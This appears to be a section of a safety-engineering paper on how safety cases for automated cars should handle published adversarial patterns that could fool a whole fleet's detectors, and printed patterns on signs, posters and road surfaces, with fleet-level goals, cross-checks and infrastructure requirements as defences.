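### One pattern and a whole fleet

A safety case usually argues about one car, but every car with the same detector may have the same weakness. A published adversarial pattern that exploits it could put all of those cars at risk on the same day, whereas a million copies of a part that fails at random will not all fail in the same week.

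The argument can be repaired by adding a goal about the fleet, for example: "Within {days} of learning of a working adversarial pattern, the carmaker can change or restrict the function in every affected car." A carmaker can rehearse this and measure how long it takes. Lee and colleagues' argument pattern for changing systems then supports the updated version, with evidence that it performs no worse than the old one and that engineers can reverse the update.

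Engineers could train the detector on the published pattern within days, but they might still not know whether the update had created other weaknesses. Switching off the detector instead would leave the car with only its slower response to the lidar, and switching off the whole function would remove protection from everyone because of a few attackers.

Using different detectors across the fleet could limit how many cars one pattern affects. However, each detector would need its own tests and safety argument, and some patterns also work against detectors they weren't designed for.

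### Signs, posters and roads

An attacker can put a pattern on a bus shelter, a road sign or the road surface, where it may affect cars from several manufacturers. None of these manufacturers owns the object or has the right to remove it. A life-sized photograph of a pedestrian could also cause false braking, even if whoever put it up meant no harm.

The carmaker can give less weight to anything that exists only as an image. A lidar can often distinguish a flat poster from a person, and a map can show that a sign does not belong where the camera reports it. For attacks that these checks miss, the safety case has to state what it assumes about the road. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to monitor such assumptions during operation and to reduce the risk when one no longer holds. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend deriving resilience requirements for the whole transport service, including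 its infrastructure, before assigning them to individual systems. For example, the road authority might be required to remove a reported pattern within a day.

That requirement works only if the authority accepts it, because the carmaker cannot enforce it. A maintenance worker may not recognise a colourful print as a hazard, especially if it looks like an advertisement. Until someone removes the print, the carmaker can only warn its cars about the location or restrict the function there, and both depend on someone having noticed the pattern.
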